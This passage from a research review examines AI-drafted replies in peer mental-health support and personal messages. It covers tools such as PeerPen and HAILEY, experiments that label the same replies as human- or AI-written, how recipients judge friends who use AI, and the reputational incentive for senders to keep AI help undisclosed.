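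The 15 participants, all living in the United States, each spent about an hour on a video call. They answered four or five real posts, thinking aloud as they worked and rating each reply from 1 to 5, and then talked about the experience. Eight described themselves mainly as observers of mental health communities and said they seldom replied because they were uncomfortable writing supportive messages. Drafting tools are meant to help people like them take part.

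| Quality of the reply | Generated (17 replies) | Revised (54 replies) |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to read | 4.82 | 4.80 |
| Shows empathy | 4.59 | 4.63 |
| Builds a connection | 4.24 | 4.30 |
| Gives practical guidance | 3.82 | 4.24 |
| Avoids harmful or judgmental suggestions | 4.82 | 4.74 |
| Keeps the content of my original | Not asked | 4.33 |
| Keeps my tone and style | Not asked | 4.22 |

Writers gave these ratings to their own replies just after finishing them, so the ratings don't measure how a support seeker would have received the replies. The two features differed clearly only in practical guidance, where revised replies did better. The ratings for content and style varied most. Some participants thought a revised reply still sounded like them, and others evidently didn't.

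The interviews help explain the spread. One participant was afraid of saying the wrong thing and setting someone off, and wanted "a launch pad" to build on. Several observers said the tool would make them more willing to reply. Others found the text generic, and two had to correct its spelling and grammar. For one person, the tool saved no effort because the text didn't match their voice or "what I would actually say to someone in that situation".

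### Writing first and revising afterwards

Participants felt more like authors when they wrote something before the model did. One who called the result "about a 50-50 effort between the AI and myself" felt most secure writing a reply first and then using "Improve" to strengthen it. Two others felt they were mostly cleaning up the AI's text, and one of them suggested that the supporter write first and PeerPen tidy up afterward.

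Kim and colleagues conclude that the order of the contributions matters more than their size. A supporter who writes first has to read the post and decide what to say to this person, and can then judge whether each suggestion says the same thing better. A supporter who starts from a draft has no earlier intention to compare it with and can only judge whether it is good enough. Many quite different drafts would be good enough, so approving one is weak evidence of what the supporter would have said.

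In Goffman's terms, a supporter who writes first chooses the sentiments, even if the model later supplies much of the wording, while one who starts from the model's draft takes on sentiments the model chose. But writing first doesn't fully protect a supporter's authorship. In HAILEY's example, the supporter had decided to reassure the other person, and the suggested replacement acknowledged the struggle instead. The replacement is probably a better reply, but it changes what the supporter says as well as how they say it.

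The PeerPen study can't establish that writing order is the cause. The researchers didn't assign people to write first or second, and a full draft supplies more text than a few edits do, so order and amount changed together. The finding also concerns only how supporters feel about their replies. A support seeker sees the finished text, and either process could have produced the same sentence.

Writing first also lets supporters include their own experience. Two participants said they would normally draw on their own lives to relate to the person who had posted. PeerPen couldn't do that, and its suggestions stayed general.

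A tool could leave all the wording to the supporter. Kim and colleagues propose a "check" function, which they did not build, that would warn when a reply is too directive or doesn't acknowledge the person's feelings, without rewriting it. The HAILEY researchers had tested a similar approach with 30 additional participants, who could ask for empathy scores on their replies but got no suggested sentences. The classifier gave these replies an average empathy score of 2.24, compared with 1.77 for replies written with the main version, which suggested sentences. But human raters preferred the replies written with suggested sentences by 47.84% to 37.94%. The participants who saw scores had probably learned to write replies that the classifier would score highly.

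### Authorship spillover

Several PeerPen participants worried that once AI help became widely available, people would begin to doubt that supporters who never used the tool had written their own messages. Kim and colleagues call this authorship spillover.

Suppose a grief forum adds a "Generate" button and all its members know about it. One member, who lost his mother last year, spends half an hour replying to a woman whose mother has just died. She can't tell whether his reply took half an hour or a few seconds, so it is now weaker evidence that somebody cared enough to write it, even though he didn't use the button.

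This can happen even if every AI-assisted reply is kind and accurate. Better models wouldn't prevent it, and might make it worse because AI-assisted and unassisted replies would be harder to tell apart. Only the supporter who uses the button saves effort, but the doubt affects everyone who writes or reads on the forum. One participant imagined members asking, "Am I talking to a person, or just a bot?"

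Participants predicted other harms as well:

- Replies across a community would start to sound alike.
- Some supporters would send text they hadn't read properly. One participant worried that the AI might write "I'm really glad to hear that" by mistake and the supporter would miss it.
- Supporters would stop thinking about how the other person feels, because the tool would spare them the effort.
- A suicidal person who learned that a reply came from AI might conclude that nobody could be bothered to write. A community moderator thought this could push someone "deeper in there".

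The participant who raised the third concern would still have used PeerPen to answer an anonymous stranger, but not someone they knew personally. Five participants were uncomfortable using AI to answer emotionally heavy or suicidal posts, and several said they wouldn't do so no matter how good the text was.

These are all predictions, because no community used PeerPen and nobody measured trust before and after a community adopted a tool. Kim and colleagues write that the participants' reflections are not direct evidence of how support seekers would feel. The people most opposed to AI writing probably stayed out of the study, which would make the predictions too mild. But the interviewers asked about authenticity and trust, and people tend to raise concerns when asked for them, so the predictions may instead be too negative.

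Earlier experiments cited in *AI Rules?* (Lloyd, Gosciak and colleagues, 2024) indirectly support part of the idea. In them, people viewed others more negatively, and trusted them less, when they thought those others were using AI. If that holds on a peer-support forum, suspicion would do some damage there whether or not it was correct. The experiments don't show that adding a tool makes people suspicious of everyone. To test that, researchers could compare how members rate human-written replies in similar communities with and without such a tool.

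### What PeerPen's researchers propose on disclosure

Kim and colleagues think a label such as "AI-generated" is too crude, because it would not distinguish a supporter who accepted one suggested phrase from one who sent a complete draft unread. They propose that platforms record whether each reply is AI-generated, AI-revised or lightly AI-assisted. Each community could then decide what to display. HAILEY's results support recording how supporters used the AI in each reply, not just which tool was on, because some inserted HAILEY's sentences and others only took ideas from them.

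They also suggest a setting that lets support seekers choose whether to receive replies co-written with AI. Koko's recipients had no such choice, as far as Morris's accounts show. The setting would come much closer to consent than a label does. But people who decline would still need to get replies, which could be difficult on a platform that introduced AI because it had too few supporters.

Individual consent would not deal with spillover, since a member who declines AI-assisted replies still takes part in a community where others write them. Kim and colleagues therefore want moderators and members to decide together whether to offer a tool, how much it may write and whether to restrict it on high-risk posts. They describe an imbalance that any such decision has to address. The tool makes writing easier for supporters and gives them confidence, but support seekers may get messages that feel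 less like another person's attention.

The researchers leave open how much to disclose. A label may make a good reply seem less authentic, but hiding the AI's part adds to doubt about who wrote what. Labels could reduce that doubt only if people trusted that all AI-assisted messages were labeled. If members believe that supporters often paste in ChatGPT text without saying so, they can infer very little from a missing label.

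Building the tool into the platform would at least give supporters less reason to copy a stranger's post into an outside chatbot. Kim and colleagues consider this an advantage, provided the platform has clear rules on who sees the data and how long it keeps them. They warn against reading their study as an endorsement of AI in mental health.

### Rules on AI-written replies

Volunteers already use outside tools. Neville interviewed volunteer counsellors at Crisis Text Line, a US service that supports people in crisis by text message. Some used ChatGPT to proofread, and others looked up mental health topics or ways to respond to a particular kind of crisis. One would ask ChatGPT for an overview of a problem, summarise one or two points and add an idea of their own. Another pasted in parts of real conversations to get suggestions. The service gives volunteers reference material that qualified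 experts have checked, and a person texting in may assume the advice comes from there.

On Reddit, each community, or subreddit, makes its own rules. Lloyd and colleagues collected the published rules of English-language subreddits in July 2023 and again in November 2024. Only 1.2% had a rule about AI in November 2024, but that was more than twice as many as in July 2023. Among the largest 1% of subreddits, 17% had one. These rules were most common in communities about art and celebrities and less common in social support communities. They covered images more often than text, and the most common concerns were quality and authenticity.

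These figures are two years old, and a community without a written rule may still object to AI replies. Several moderators of mental health subreddits refused to let Kim and colleagues recruit there, citing their members' vulnerability and community norms about research, so the refusals don't show opposition to AI writing itself. But individual members and moderators also criticised the idea of using AI to write supportive replies, and some of them declined to take part even after the researchers explained that they weren't promoting the tool.

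TalkLife's public guidance is more general. According to its help page *Why was my post comment or message removed*, moderators usually remove a reply because it breaks the Community Guidelines, and the user gets an automated message naming the type of violation. The page doesn't mention AI-written replies. Nor does an unofficial online copy of TalkLife's *Safeguarding*, which describes automated systems that flag harmful posts for human review and promises "comfort through genuine human connection". A supporter could reasonably read that promise as a reason not to paste in a chatbot's reply, but might still think it allows help with a sentence or two.

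Some crisis services have taken clearer positions. Neville reports that Trans Lifeline says its support is always human-led and not shaped by machine learning. Crisis Text Line uses AI for training and to decide which conversations are most urgent, but says human counsellors handle every conversation. A counsellor could still handle a conversation while sending advice that came from ChatGPT. Neville argues that services should extend their policies to AI that volunteers and staff use on their own, since a person who chose a helpline for its human support would expect it throughout the conversation.

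## Experiments that label comforting messages as human or AI

Support seekers in the HAILEY and PeerPen studies were never told that an AI had helped with a reply. Psychologists have studied the effect of disclosure separately, in experiments where people describe something that is troubling them, get a reply, and learn who supposedly wrote it. Comparing an AI's reply with a person's can't isolate this effect, because the replies also differ in wording, and either difference could change the ratings.

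### Crossing the true source with the stated source

The solution is to vary a reply's author and its label independently. An AI writes half of the replies and people write the other half. Within each half, the researchers tell some recipients that a person wrote the reply and others that an AI did, so two of the four groups hear something false. Comparing AI and human replies under the same label measures the quality of the words, and comparing the two labels on the same kind of reply measures the effect of the label. Koko's 2018 experiment had only half of this design, because peers wrote every reply.

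*AI can help people feel heard* (Yin, Jia and Wakslak, 2024) tested all four combinations of actual author and stated author, human or AI. Later researchers usually compare their results with this study's. Participants recorded a description of a complex situation they were dealing with, and either another participant or Bing Chat, Microsoft's chatbot at the time, wrote a reply of similar length. The original participants then returned to read the reply, labeled as human or AI, and rated how much it made them feel understood, validated, affirmed, seen, accepted and cared for. The study measured feeling heard as the average of these six ratings, each on a scale from 1 to 7. In total, 456 people finished the study.

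*실험 & 통계 분석 실습*, a Korean course page on statistics, reruns the analysis on the study's public data. Its averages for each source and each label imply roughly these results for the four groups:

| | Recipient told "a human wrote this" | Recipient told "an AI wrote this" |
|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat wrote it | 6.1 | 5.4 |
| A person wrote it | 5.5 | 4.8 |

Bing Chat's replies scored 0.57 points higher than people's, and the AI label lowered scores by 0.68 points. There was no sign that the label hurt one kind of reply more than the other (p = .937). When replies were labeled truthfully, the two effects nearly cancelled out (0.57 − 0.68 = −0.11), and chance could easily explain the remaining gap (p = .561). A study with only those two groups would have suggested that people and AI comfort others equally well, and would have missed both effects.

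The top-left group most resembles ghostwriting, since its members read an AI's words and believed a person had written them. They felt more heard than any other group, scoring about 0.6 points higher than people who knowingly received a human reply. If only these immediate ratings mattered, concealing the AI's role would be the better choice.

The bottom-right group read a person's words, believed an AI had written them, and felt the least heard. That mistaken belief lowered their ratings by about half a standard deviation (d = 0.51, where d is the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of the ratings). Authorship spillover could have the same kind of effect on replies that forum members write entirely by themselves.

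The AI label lowered recipients' sense of connection to the responder by 0.93 points, but lowered their ratings of how accurately the reply captured what they had said by only 0.32. A plausible explanation is that recipients can check a summary against their own story whoever wrote it, while feeling connected depends on there being a person to connect with.

Bing Chat's replies seem to have done better partly because they focused on feelings. In a follow-up study, outside raters scored them higher than the human replies on emotional support (5.76 against 4.64) and lower on practical suggestions (3.28 against 4.31). The human replies came from untrained people who, like many peer supporters, tended to give advice.

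The label effect also depended on recipients' opinion of AI. Among people neutral towards Bing Chat, replies labelled as human were rated about 0.90 points higher than those labelled as AI. Each further point of liking, on a scale from −3 to 3, reduced that gap by about 0.41, so it nearly disappeared among people who liked Bing Chat moderately well. In a press release from USC (2024), the researchers' university, Wakslak wondered whether the penalty for the AI label would shrink as people get used to AI. The release also reports that people felt uneasy when they knew an empathetic reply came from AI.

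### The same kind of reply under two labels

Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, varied only the label. Across nine studies with 6,282 participants, an AI wrote all the replies to people's accounts of emotional situations, and the researchers attributed them either to an AI or to a human. Participants who believed a human had written the replies rated them as more empathic and supportive, and reported more positive and fewer negative emotions. The result held for different reply lengths, delays and language models.

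In the first study, participants described a recent emotional experience and waited 60 seconds while the AI or "another participant" supposedly wrote a reply. Replies labeled as human were rated more empathic, but the effect was modest (d = 0.34). If you picked one person from each group at random, the one who believed a human wrote the reply would give the higher empathy rating about 60% of the time. The label effect was d = 0.43 on a measure of shared warmth, energy and trust.

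The finding held up in a smaller replication. Zhao (2025), in *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*, repeated the first study with a newer model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, in place of GPT-4 and analysed 272 participants. The label effect was larger than in the original study for empathy (d = 0.47) and slightly smaller for shared warmth (d = 0.37).

Researchers commonly divide empathy into three parts: understanding what someone feels (cognitive), feeling it with them (affective), and caring enough to want to help (motivational). Rubin and colleagues had the AI write replies that each emphasised one part. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *It Feels Like AI Understands, But Do We Care?*, replies that mainly showed understanding got almost the same ratings whether they were labelled human or AI, while those that expressed shared feeling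 or care were rated lower when participants thought an AI had written them. People seem ready to believe that an AI understands them, but not that it shares their feelings or cares. This fits the gap between accuracy and connection in Yin and colleagues' data.

A condolence note consists almost entirely of shared feeling and care, so an AI label probably weakens it more than it weakens a message that explains or advises.

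Participants could also choose between an immediate AI reply and a later human one. Many preferred to wait, and Workplace Insight's *People put a value on human connection* reports that some were willing to wait days or weeks. They expected a human to understand them better, care more and make them feel less lonely. Some chose to wait just to have a human read what they had written, even without a reply. A supporter who uses AI to draft a reply can satisfy that wish by reading the message properly first, but not by pasting it in unread and sending back the result, however well worded.

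### Recipients who suspected AI help

In the experiments so far, the researchers told participants whether a human or an AI wrote the reply. People who receive ghostwritten messages usually have to judge for themselves. Suppose a man writes that he has lost his job after eleven years, and a stranger replies that this must be a huge shock and that his feelings are completely valid. Nobody has mentioned AI, but the phrasing reminds the man of ChatGPT.

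Rubin and colleagues asked participants who believed a human had replied how much they thought an AI had helped, though the researchers had given them no reason to think one had. The more participants believed that AI had edited the reply, the less empathic they found it, according to the summary in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026). Ratings of support followed the same pattern.

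If suspicion is responsible, staying silent about AI help protects a sender less than the four-group experiment suggests. Recipients in the top-left group gave high ratings to AI-written messages after being assured that a human wrote them. A friend who sends an AI-written message gives no such assurance, and a recipient who starts to suspect AI help may discount the message without asking.

But the correlation doesn't establish that suspicion lowered the ratings. Rubin and colleagues write that the belief "reduced" perceived empathy, which is a stronger claim than this evidence supports. They assigned the labels at random, so the two label groups otherwise differed only by chance, but they did not assign suspicion, and people who suspected AI help may have differed from the others in several ways.

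The low rating could instead have produced the suspicion. The man might first find the reply hollow and then look for an explanation, and AI help is an obvious one. Some feature of the reply could also have caused both. An AI had written every reply, so the suspicious participants were right. Each reply responded to a different experience, so some must have been more formulaic than others, and a stock phrase can both disappoint a reader and look like a chatbot's work.

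People who distrust strangers online or dislike AI may also be quicker to suspect its use and give low ratings to anything they receive in a study. No one told participants what to believe, but some may not have considered AI help until a researcher asked about it.

There is still good reason to think that suspicion causes part of the drop. The randomly assigned labels show that a belief about the author can change how people judge the same kind of reply, and it would be odd if a belief mattered only when a researcher supplied it. A flat reply probably arouses suspicion, which then makes the reply seem flatter. We can't determine from the correlation how much of the drop comes from the reply itself and how much from the suspicion.

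Zhao's replication adds only weak evidence. Participants rated how much they suspected the other source had helped, from 0 (no help) to 10 (heavy help). Among those who thought a human had replied, each standard deviation of extra suspicion that AI had helped went with a rating of the reply about 0.3 points lower. Among those who thought an AI had replied, suspected human help went with a drop of about 0.1. The difference was not statistically significant (p = .281), but the sample was probably too small to detect a modest one. Zhao also wonders whether people are becoming more tolerant of AI help, as long as they think the reply still comes from another person.

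Anat Perry, who co-wrote the original paper, gives a broader warning in *Why Human Empathy Still Matters in the Age of AI*, from BFHU, the British supporters of Perry's university. As people come to assume that every message is AI-generated, Perry says, "the more we rely on AI, the more our words risk feeling hollow." Perry is describing authorship spillover across a whole society. The experiments make this plausible, but they compare people at one moment and so can't show trust declining over time. To test the effect of suspicion, researchers could tell a randomly chosen group of recipients that people on the platform often use AI drafts, then give all recipients human-written replies.

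### What people choose and what they rate highly

A recipient might rate an AI's message highly and still prefer to hear from a person. Wenger and colleagues tested this by letting people choose the source and always labelling it truthfully. In three of their four studies, participants imagined themselves in a series of situations, such as arriving to visit their father and learning that he had died in his sleep. Each time, they chose a deck marked "HUMAN" or "AI" and read a reply from that source. In the last study, they described events from their own lives.

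Participants chose the human between 57% and 62% of the time, yet in every study they rated the AI replies as more empathic, or better overall, than the human ones. They also said the AI replies made them feel more heard. The researchers call this combination the AI empathy choice paradox.

The AI's lead depended heavily on who wrote the human replies. Its replies scored about 0.83 points higher for empathy, on a seven-point scale, than those of undergraduate research assistants, who each wrote 40. They scored only 0.18 points higher than a selection of the best human replies, some of which came from trained crisis responders. In the study of people's own experiences, the lead was 0.26 points.

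Participants also thought that more effort had gone into the AI replies, the opposite of Rob Morris's reaction to GPT-3's drafts at Koko. Wenger and colleagues suggest that people may have answered as if the AI were human. Replies that seemed to take more effort generally got higher ratings, and this link was stronger for human replies in two of the three studies that tested this. Someone who sends a ghostwritten message could therefore get credit for work they didn't do.

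The ratings are hard to compare because participants read only replies from the source they had just chosen, so the AI replies went to people who wanted one at that moment. Someone might choose AI for trouble at work and a human for a death in the family.

In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, published in August 2026, Shi, Fang and colleagues asked participants whether they would rather discuss a recent emotional experience with an AI or a human stranger, then randomly assigned them to one or the other regardless of their preference. The researchers told participants which one they had been assigned and had them exchange messages for five minutes. The AI was GPT-4o in one experiment and Claude Opus 4.6 in the other. The main analysis covered 944 people who shared an experience.

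People who wanted an AI and got one rated the conversation higher than people who talked to a human did. People who wanted a human but got an AI gave about the same ratings for empathy and enjoyment as people with human partners, but were somewhat more satisfied. Among people who talked with a human, getting their preferred partner made no significant difference. The researchers had a language model score the AI's messages, and it rated them equally empathic whether or not the participant had wanted an AI, so the difference seems to lie in how people received the messages.

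The title attributes the effect to choosing, but the experiments randomised only the partner. People who asked for an AI already thought it less judgmental and better at giving advice, and that opinion might have raised their ratings even if nobody had offered them a choice. Yin and colleagues' finding that people who like AI mind the label less is consistent with this.

Most participants chose the AI (63% to 76%), whereas Wenger and colleagues' participants had tended to prefer humans. Shi and colleagues think that expecting a live conversation with a stranger made people worry more about being judged. A platform therefore cannot assume that its users all have the same preference. Preferences also shift with experience. After the conversation, 70.1% of those who had talked to the AI would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a human. If a peer-support platform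 asks users about AI only at sign-up, their answers may soon be outdated.

The participants who asked for a human and got an AI are the most relevant to ghostwriting, because someone who writes to a friend or posts on a peer-support forum has usually asked for a person. These participants, however, learned about the switch before they began.

### Results in which AI keeps its lead

Yin and colleagues found that truthfully labelled AI and human replies were rated about equally, but several other teams found that AI replies were rated higher. In *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht (2025) asked 556 people to read short accounts of good and bad experiences and compare a GPT-4 reply with a human one. Readers found the AI replies more compassionate and preferred them, whether or not the source was shown, even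 when the human replies came from volunteers trained to answer a Toronto crisis line.

AI-written replies labelled as AI can still score higher than human ones, even if the label lowers their scores. *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (Festor, Snels and Kleinberg, 2026) uses the crossed design to separate the effect of the label from the effect of who wrote the reply. Participants rated advice to a friend facing a breakup, half of it written by people and half by GPT-4. In the first experiment, with 641 participants, the AI's advice scored higher for overall quality, understanding and motivation to help under every label, and the label had no significant effect on any measure. With truthful labels, the AI's advice averaged 3.91 out of 5 for quality and the human advice 3.64.

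The paper's summary calls the evidence for a bias against AI-labelled text "limited", but that description fits the second experiment, with 500 participants, less well. The researchers made the label more prominent by repeating it on every page with an icon of a person or a robot. The AI label then lowered overall quality ratings from 3.91 to 3.60 and emotional empathy ratings from 3.41 to 3.08. Its effect on motivational empathy narrowly missed their strict threshold (p = .012, against a required .01). The AI's text still scored higher on most measures.

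In the first experiment, 288 of the 931 participants could not correctly recall their instructions afterwards, although the instructions had reminded them of the stated author three times. The researchers excluded them from the analysis, but a platform's users will include people who overlook its label.

AI-written text doesn't always have an advantage. Festor and colleagues cite work by Shen and colleagues in which people found human-written stories more empathic than AI-written ones, regardless of who they believed the author was. PsyPost's *AI therapy is rated higher for empathy* describes AI-written therapy texts that lost their advantage once people learned that a machine had written them.

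So whether AI or human messages are rated higher under truthful labels depends on the kind of text, the skill of the human writers and probably the model. A more consistent finding is that people rate comparable text lower when it is labeled as AI-written, though this effect is small in some experiments and undetectable in others. It may also be weaker among outside readers. Ovsyannikova and colleagues and Festor and colleagues both asked people to judge comfort or advice meant for somebody else, so these readers had no need to feel cared about themselves.

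### From an "AI" label to a person who used AI

Almost all of these studies involve strangers. Recipients can judge a stranger's kindness only from the message, so good wording counts for a lot. A friend's message also reflects the relationship's past and future, and people may judge a known sender who used AI quite differently. Wenger and colleagues acknowledge that an AI that outperforms a stranger would not necessarily outperform someone close to the recipient.

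Most participants read a single message, or a series of unrelated ones, and rated it immediately. Feeling heard for a minute in a paid online study might not make someone less lonely a week later, and a person who reads one well-written reply can't tell that the tenth will sound just like it. Participants also knew that the study included a reply, whereas someone who posts for support doesn't know whether anyone will answer.

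The timing of the label also matters. Yin and colleagues' participants learned the stated source along with the reply, so those who wrongly thought a human wrote it still thought so when they rated it. Their high scores don't measure how they would have felt on finding out later. Someone who treasures a condolence message for a month and then discovers that ChatGPT was used to write it has a different experience from someone who sees a label at the top, and may think about the sender not telling them as much as about the message itself.

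These experiments differ most from ghostwriting in what the label implies. "An AI wrote this" means that perhaps no person read the recipient's story, but the sender of a ghostwritten message has usually read the story, decided to answer and approved the words. Some participants would wait just for a human to read their account, so a label that mentioned the human sender might preserve much of what people value.

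An experiment on medical advice gives some reason to doubt this. Reis, Reis and Kunde, in *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, labelled advice as coming from a human, an AI, or "human + AI". Compared with the human label, the AI label lowered perceived empathy by d = 0.27 and the joint label by d = 0.26. Ratings of reliability fell by similar amounts, so adding a human to the AI label did not visibly improve how people rated the advice.

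Medical advice is mostly information, though, and the label "human + AI" is as vague as Koko's was. Readers might imagine a doctor who corrected an AI's mistakes or one who pasted in its answer without checking it. People receiving comfort might react very differently to "a volunteer read your post and wrote this reply, then used AI to improve the wording" than to "a volunteer sent a reply that AI wrote".

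## How people judge a friend or partner who used AI

Someone who receives a condolence message from a friend may take it as a sign that he is kind, or that she matters to him. The experiments with strangers' replies mostly measured how comforting the words were. Other researchers have asked people what they think of a sender who used AI, and most have found that people think less of him. They are less sure why, and whether recipients suspect AI when nobody mentions it.

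### The Taylor experiment

*Artificial intelligence and perceived effort in relationship maintenance* (2023) describes an online experiment in which 208 people imagined receiving a message of support, advice or birthday wishes from a close friend, Taylor. Each participant learned either that Taylor had written the message alone, had used AI to revise it, or had revised it with another person's help.

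Participants thought Taylor had made less effort when AI helped than when Taylor worked alone. They were also less satisfied with the friendship and less certain of Taylor's commitment to it. The researchers had expected this based on equity theory, which holds that people judge a relationship partly by what each side puts in. Lead author Bingjie Liu said in Ohio State University's *AI can help write a message to a friend* (2023) that the effect goes beyond the message.

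Participants made similar judgments whether Taylor had help from AI or from another person, with no significant difference in perceived effort, satisfaction, uncertainty or how appropriate the help seemed. They apparently minded that Taylor had handed over part of the work, not just that AI had done it.

The experiment was too small to rule out a moderate extra penalty for getting help from AI rather than from another person. Each kind of help had about 69 participants, and a comparison of two groups that size will often miss a difference of less than half a standard deviation. Even if there is no extra penalty, AI makes this kind of help much more common, because people can use a model to revise every text they send, and few would ask that of a friend.

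Scott Claessens and colleagues also found that effort matters, in six studies with 3,935 British participants. The University of Kent's *Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence* reports that participants judged people who used AI for tasks ranging from computer code and daily schedules to love letters, apologies and wedding vows. They criticised AI use far more for personal tasks than for practical ones. People who used AI for a personal message seemed lazier and less caring, authentic and trustworthy, even when they gave good reasons and were honest about it.

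Claessens and colleagues think people read effort as a sign of how much someone cares about the task. That would explain why the penalty is smaller for code, since few people expect programmers to show they care by writing every line themselves. Claessens told the Associated Press that AI might be justified in some personal messages, for example when partners don't share a native language or the writer has dyslexia. In those cases, the recipient can see a reason for using AI that is unrelated to how much the sender cares.

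### Weaker evidence of warmth

Khadpe and colleagues argue that recipients think less of a sender for using AI because the message is then weaker evidence of the sender's character, since a cold person with the same tool could have sent it too. They call the strength of this evidence "signal diagnosticity". They favor this explanation over the possibility that recipients take the AI use itself as a sign that the sender is cold.

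In their first study, 119 people from the survey platform Prolific imagined planning a neighbourhood event with a friend called John. The event went badly, and John sent a short message that either apologised or blamed the participant. Half the participants saw the same message with a label saying that AI had helped write parts of it. They then rated, from 1 to 9, how likely a warm person would be to communicate this way, and how likely a cold person would be. The researchers combined the two ratings into a signal-validity score:

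signal validity for warmth = W ÷ (W + C)

The score is W ÷ (W + C), where W is the rating for a warm person and C is the rating for a cold one. Suppose a participant gives John's apology an 8 for a warm person and a 2 for a cold one. The score is 8 ÷ (8 + 2) = 0.80, so the apology is good evidence of warmth. If the label makes her think a cold person could have sent it just as easily, both ratings might be 8. The score would then fall to 8 ÷ (8 + 8) = 0.50, and the apology wouldn't help her tell a warm person from a cold one. A score below 0.50 would mean the apology is evidence of coldness.

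The apology averaged 0.75 and the blaming message 0.39 without the label, and both averaged 0.50 with it.

A reader who knows John can combine this evidence with her existing opinion of him. Suppose she was 90% sure that he is warm, which is odds of 9 to 1. If we treat the ratings as probabilities, a score of 0.75 means that a warm person is three times as likely as a cold one to send the message. Her odds rise to 27 to 1, or about 96%. A score of 0.50 leaves her at 90%, and a score of 0.39 lowers her to about 85%. So an AI-labelled apology doesn't lower her opinion of John, but it also doesn't raise it the way an apology he wrote himself would.

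That describes the average participant. Individual scores for the labelled apology varied quite widely around 0.50, so some people must have taken it as a sign of coldness.

In a second study, another 280 people from Prolific each read one of four messages from John and rated his warmth directly on a scale from 1 to 7.

| John's message | Warmth without label | Warmth with AI label |
|---|---|---|
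| Thanks | 5.59 | 4.76 |
| Apology | 5.83 | 4.75 |
| Brag | 4.08 | 4.31 |
| Blame | 4.08 | 4.22 |

The AI label lowered John's rating by about a point when he apologised and by slightly less when he thanked someone. He still seemed warmer after an AI-assisted apology than after bragging or blaming others in his own words.

The evidence on brags and blame is weaker. Khadpe and colleagues conclude that AI help makes the sender of a cold message seem less cold, but neither of those small increases was statistically significant, nor was the rise from 0.39 to 0.50 in the first study. The results show that the label didn't hurt John when he was unpleasant. This could happen if the label only weakens evidence, as the researchers think, or if people slightly dislike AI use in every message and that dislike cancels out the benefit of a weaker insult.

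Participants' explanations fit the researchers' account better. Those who saw the label said why they thought John had used AI, and the researchers sorted the answers into 145 mentions of a reason:

- He needed help finding the words (73).
- The topic was sensitive (30).
- He was short of time (22).
- He was lazy (11).
- He didn't really care about the other person (9).

Khadpe and colleagues classify laziness as a lack of competence, though a friend who is too lazy to write his own apology may also seem uncaring. Even counting laziness, only 20 of the 145 mentions reflect badly on John's warmth. Most participants pictured someone who meant well and struggled to say so, but their rating of his competence fell from 4.70 to 4.09.

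None of John's messages offered comfort, but Khadpe and colleagues cite earlier work by Liu and others in which people who sent condolences also seemed less warm when AI appeared to have helped write them.

### What recipients assume when nobody mentions AI

In these experiments, the researchers told participants that the friend had used AI. Zhu and Molnar (2025), in *Blissful (A)Ignorance*, included a group that was told nothing about AI. They recruited 647 English-speaking Americans through Prolific in November 2024, without saying that the study concerned AI. Participants imagined getting an email from someone called Alex, then rated Alex on ten traits such as sincerity, friendliness and thoughtfulness. Depending on the scenario, Alex was a close friend saying thank you, a colleague giving feedback, or an applicant for a job as a nanny or data analyst.

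ChatGPT had written all the emails, but participants heard different things about them. The scores below are standardised, so zero is about the average for the whole sample.

| What participants heard | Average impression of Alex |
|---|---|
| Nothing about AI | 0.43 |
| Alex wrote every word | 0.39 |
| Either Alex or a chatbot could have written it | 0.13 |
| A chatbot wrote all of it and Alex changed nothing | −0.94 |

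Alex made a much worse impression on people who knew Alex had used AI than on people told that Alex had written every word (d = 1.69). People told nothing about AI judged Alex as if there were no chance of it. Those told that either was possible gave clearly lower ratings, so the people told nothing apparently hadn't thought of AI at all, rather than suspecting it and giving Alex the benefit of the doubt.

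Zhu and Molnar estimate how suspicious that third group was by treating its score as a weighted average of the two certain cases. The implied chance that a chatbot had written the message is the drop from the human score divided by the full gap between human and AI:

(0.39 − 0.13) ÷ (0.39 + 0.94) ≈ 0.19

The figure for the close friend's thank-you email was 18%. Zhu and Molnar call these impressions overly positive because 46% of participants had themselves used a chatbot to write or edit a message to someone in the previous two weeks. That comparison is a little unfair, since the 46% includes anyone who had done so even once, and participants had done so on only about two days out of fourteen on average. Chatbots probably wrote well below 46% of messages from start to finish, and perhaps below 19%. The group who heard nothing is better evidence of naivety, since they made no allowance for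 AI at all.

People may be especially trusting of friends. Participants guessed that 42% of Americans had ever used a chatbot to write or edit a message to someone, but that only 34% of the people close to them had. Zhu and Molnar suggest that people may prefer not to think their friends do this, or may consider a false accusation worse than being fooled.

Dolan (2026), in *People remain "blissfully ignorant" of AI use in everyday messages*, reports a second experiment with 654 new participants seven months later. It included texts apologising for a cancelled dinner and produced the same results. Participants who knew about the AI believed the sender had put less time and thought into the message, and that it reflected the sender's real feelings less accurately. The lower ratings for mental effort and accuracy statistically accounted for the whole penalty.

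Experience with AI made little difference. According to the University of Michigan, people who used it at least every other day penalised someone they knew had used AI slightly less, but were no more suspicious than others when nobody mentioned AI.

These experiments are about a year and a half old, and people may have grown warier since. The results suggest that many of Rubin and colleagues' participants hadn't thought of AI help until the researchers asked about it, so authorship spillover may depend on reminders. A "Generate" button on a grief forum reminds members of AI, whereas a text from a friend usually doesn't.

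### The incentive to stay silent

Someone who has used AI can protect his reputation by saying nothing. In Zhu and Molnar's experiment, Alex scored 0.43 when nothing was said about who wrote the email, regardless of who had written it, and 1.37 points lower when it was revealed that AI had written all of it. Someone who wrote his own message has no reason to mention it either, because people already assume it. If everyone keeps quiet, recipients rarely learn how common AI help is, so they have little reason to become suspicious. Molnar told Dolan that heavy users can come across as more articulate without being judged for it unless they admit to using AI, and questioned why they would.

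The risk of discovery changes this less than one might expect. If being found out were only as damaging as owning up, a sender who cared about nothing but his reputation would always do better to take the chance. If it were twice as damaging, he would still do better to stay silent unless the chance of discovery was above one half. At three times the damage, the threshold would be one third. A private text usually carries a smaller risk than that, though a partner who sends hundreds of them, or leaves ChatGPT open on a shared laptop, may not be so safe. (Whether silence is wrong is a separate question.)

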